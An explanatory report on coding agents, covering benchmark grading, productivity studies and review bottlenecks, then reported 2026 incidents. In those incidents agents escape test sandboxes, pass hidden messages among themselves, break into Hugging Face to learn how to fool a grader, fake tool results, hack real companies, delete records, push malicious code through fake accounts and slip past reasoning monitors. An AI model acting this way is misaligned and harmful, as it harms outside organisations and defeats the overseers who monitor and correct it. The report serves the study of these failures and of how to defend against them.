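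Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these errors. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly by reducing failures of that kind. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

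Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audits showed, but this was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the code. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The tasks were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 larger tasks, whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Large changes involve more design decisions that tests don't check, so the results for 17-line fixes may overstate how well agents handle them.

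However, all five models are now more than a year old, and it is unclear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is wider or narrower for newer models. Among the five, merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

### Benchmarks with stricter grading

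Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to grade code by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and a list of criteria from the maintainers determine the grade. The criteria cover whether the code works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* classes some criteria as blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge code that fails them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score.

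In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The FrontierCode score appears to cover the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, so the gap reflects harder problems as well as stricter grading.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October. It has 43% more blocking criteria, and its tasks require larger changes. The table shows how some of the models scored on the old and new versions.

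| Model | New version (2.0) | Old version (1.1) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The models differ much more on the new version. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the old version and leads by about 28 on the new one. This may be partly because the new version gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the user didn't state but that a careful programmer would infer. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part. An agent that fixes only the reported one has done what the user literally asked but left the program faulty.

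The 45.5% score may understate how much of the work maintainers would accept. A solution without blocking faults can still lose points for lesser ones, so at least 45.5% of solutions have no blocking faults. Cognition's standard may also be stricter than that of real projects. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and its reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code had overlooked, one of which was a security vulnerability. Some human contributions that real projects accepted would therefore probably fail Cognition's standard too.

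Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from businesses, so models can't have seen the solutions on the public internet. In one of its ten tasks, a billing service is issuing invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and others charge no tax. Exempt customers are never charged tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still issue the invoice. The agent has to work out from the existing code how to do all this.

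The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%), and GPT-6 Astra in Codex succeeded in 27. Each system attempted every task eight times, but there were only ten tasks, so each task accounts for ten percentage points of the score. A different selection of tasks could easily change the order of the top systems. The low scores are more believable than the ranking, because models had also done worse on private code in 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of its public tasks but only 14.9% of those from private companies.

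Both benchmarks come from companies that may benefit if customers think existing tests are inadequate. Cognition sells Devin, and Specific Labs licenses private code to build tests for coding agents. Neither company's table includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current scores may be higher.

### Do agents save developers time?

Code that isn't ready to merge can still save time if correcting it is quicker than writing it from scratch. METR tested this in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools date from before July 2025.

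In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up trial with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

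This can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI makes no difference on eight of a developer's ten tasks and cuts each of the other two from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no benefit, even though AI saves 36 hours on the other two. Recording how long tasks took also became difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

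METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none. It has also tried surveys, which are cheap. METR (2026) calls them a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studying developers' ordinary work avoids some of these problems, but researchers then can't randomly assign who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

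The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer's output rises by 30% while the output of those other developers rises by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.30/1.10 − 1, or about 18%.

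Measured this way, AI had multiplied developers' output by about 1.46 as of April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of that gain came as they used it more. Output also grew further for all developers at once in early 2026, and He and colleagues can't tell whether that growth came from AI, such as better models, or from something else. They therefore put the effect of AI between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

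Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two statistical methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use. But productive developers may use AI more, which would make the gain from continued use look larger than it is.

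The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features increased more than other kinds of change. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because developers may leave a minor fault or awkward design in place instead of undoing the change.

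Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Output grew only 1.7-fold, even though AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by the end, similar to the share Anthropic reports for its own code. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to roughly $19. Few companies have such favourable conditions, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects.

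### Far more code, slightly more software

The gain shrinks further between pull requests and the software that reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing platform, using public activity and Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because some who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

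The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Activity | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the finished versions that a project gives its users, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They describe this with a standard economic formula in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. If the two have equal weight, the formula is

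*Y* = (½*X*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1 and human effort stays the same. Doubling the amount of code then raises output by only 21%, and ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by only 26%. These figures use equal weights for illustration, but with any weights, a low elasticity means that people soon become the bottleneck.

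Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but has changed little on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which could have benefited more from coding agents.

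### Where the gain is lost

Developers spend some of the time specifying the work. A developer who gives an agent a vague request has to supply the missing requirements later, after the agent has built the wrong thing. Cognition says models struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to step in. Agents follow detailed instructions well, but someone has to write them. For a change like the billing repair, that can mean working out how several kinds of customer pay tax.

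Review is the best-documented bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped partly by having people read less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
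| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The AI-written pull requests they did review took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. These pull requests attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He et al. suspect the delay came from a shortage of reviewers' time rather than worse code.

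The same trend appears elsewhere, but is concentrated among a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related open-source projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so prolific contributors probably account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their pull requests were therefore already reviewed less often than other people's before such agents were in use.

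AI reviewers could relieve the bottleneck if they caught the faults that people catch. There is little evidence on whether they do, and a second model may well miss the same unstated requirement as the model that wrote the code. Human reviewers also learn how the code works, and a project loses that knowledge when only an AI reads a change.

Fitting new code into an existing system is also difficult. In the company's projects created since 2022, developers' output rose by about 44% when they used AI, compared with about 12% in older projects, where the increase was not statistically significant. The older projects also used older technology, so age may not be the only reason. But long-lived code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down and that an agent may have no way of discovering.

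### Is the code harder to maintain?

Studies of long-term quality disagree. An earlier study of open-source projects by members of the same team found that adopting Cursor sped up development in the short term but made the code more complex in the long term. A large study by Liu and colleagues, which He and colleagues also cite, found that AI-generated code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. Popescu and colleagues found that developers rewrite or delete agent-written code more often than other code. That may be a sign of poor quality, or it may be because agents make rewriting easy.

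The main contrary evidence is a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues. Developers extended code that others had written with or without AI, and the researchers found no sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. An experiment is better than observational data at ruling out other explanations, such as teams using AI for messier projects. However, people wrote the AI-assisted code together with an assistant, so the result may not apply to code that agents write mostly on their own and that nobody reads closely.

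Maintenance also depends on whether anyone understands the code. Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that AI assistants weaken developers' understanding of their code and their sense of responsibility for it. Agents can explain unfamiliar code, which may make up for some of this, but they can't recover the reason for a decision that nobody recorded.

At He and colleagues' company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while new features grew 2.1 times. The fixes may have dealt with old bugs that developers finally had time for, or with new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is weak evidence against AI having introduced the bugs. But the share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months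 old when the data ended, too recent for slower problems to appear.

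## What damage have unattended agents done?

Poor code usually does harm slowly, and a reviewer may catch it before anyone merges it, but an agent with access to live systems can do damage while it runs. Late on 4 July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI overloaded and took down an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

The outage was an accident, but the agents were not supposed to use the service so heavily. OpenAI reports that they were taking a hacking test. They had gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June and were also using it to leave each other messages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that it could continue. After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents found another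 way to leave messages, and within the week they had broken into another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark requires an agent to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

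Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the main message board to an agent with an impossible task. The agent concluded that its assigned weakness could never reveal the flag and left a request for help where other agents might see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

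One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, much as the planners did in Cursor's browser project. Others recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results, choosing ones that were near the end of their budgets.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

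### What were the agents after?

Soon after the message board appeared, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't simply submit it. Instead, they attacked another company, largely to learn how to fool such a grader. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks without the attack.

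The evidence for this motive comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's own report puts more emphasis on stealing solutions. The two motives often overlap, and the researchers used an AI model to classify them but had no time to check the results carefully.

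Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned. Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried.

Agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked tool results, which all appear to be small experiments. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader. The researchers found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people, but could not rule out subtler tampering.

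The investigation had other limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers had no access to the main model involved. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 worth of API credits. Some commenters on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to calling the report independent when OpenAI could redact it. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

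### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by Claude models, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, but Anthropic's were connected to the internet because of a configuration error, even though the prompts described a fictional scenario without internet access. None of the prompts listed which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

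| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the test |
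| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realising it was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Anthropic found no contact between agents and no attempt by them to conceal what they had done.

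### Did the models believe it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up and accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the run one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

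Anthropic also edited the evidence and restarted the run from several points. With clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

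The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately enabled internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

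The institute then replayed the scenario in a simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most pronounced in Mythos 5. A mistaken belief that the target was part of the test therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and a line in the prompt warning that a system is real may not protect it.

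In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

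Replays can't easily settle this because they are simulations, and a model might behave well only because it has noticed the test. But the 30% figure may overstate what the newer models in Anthropic's replication would do to a real target, since they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that nothing around them was real.

### Persistence at impossible tasks

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating these incidents as the same. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and the institute did so deliberately. Martin says the common failure was a lack of monitoring. At OpenAI, though, a tool raised an alert in June, but the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

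These failures explain how the agents reached outside systems. OpenAI points to persistence to explain why they attacked them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A larger budget helps when an agent would otherwise give up too early, but when a task has no legitimate solution, it gives the agent more time to look for an illegitimate one.

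Training had rewarded this habit. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, much as in ProgramBench. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during part of the research model's training. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considers the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security.

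The risk also grows with the number of runs. If one run in 10,000 crosses a serious boundary, and the runs are independent, 20,000 runs have an 86% chance of including at least one that does. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were not independent because an agent that discovered something could share it with hundreds of others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

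### How common are such incidents?

How often unattended agents do damage depends heavily on whether they have the opportunity. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe as the four. Most of those runs probably had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) in the institute's tests, where access was open.

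Less serious misbehaviour is more widespread. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in everyday coding. The agents in the main incidents had instructions to hack something and lacked the safeguards of commercial products. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran in the commercial Codex harness with its usual instructions.

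But some agents have broken rules during ordinary tasks, without being asked to hack anything. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it could not open, and the agent tried to get around the network restrictions. Another had to set the time on a social media post. The site offered no way to do this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. These were training runs, so they don't show how often a finished product would do the same, but missing files and features are common in real work.

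### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, removed the package service from its research environment and restricted internet access there. It is also extending automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and tests. The monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

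Anthropic has added tests for the behaviours it found and agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out further measures, including stricter requirements for outside partners. The AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

However, when Anthropic tried new monitors of written reasoning on its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning presented everything as simulated. Systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Anthropic also believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
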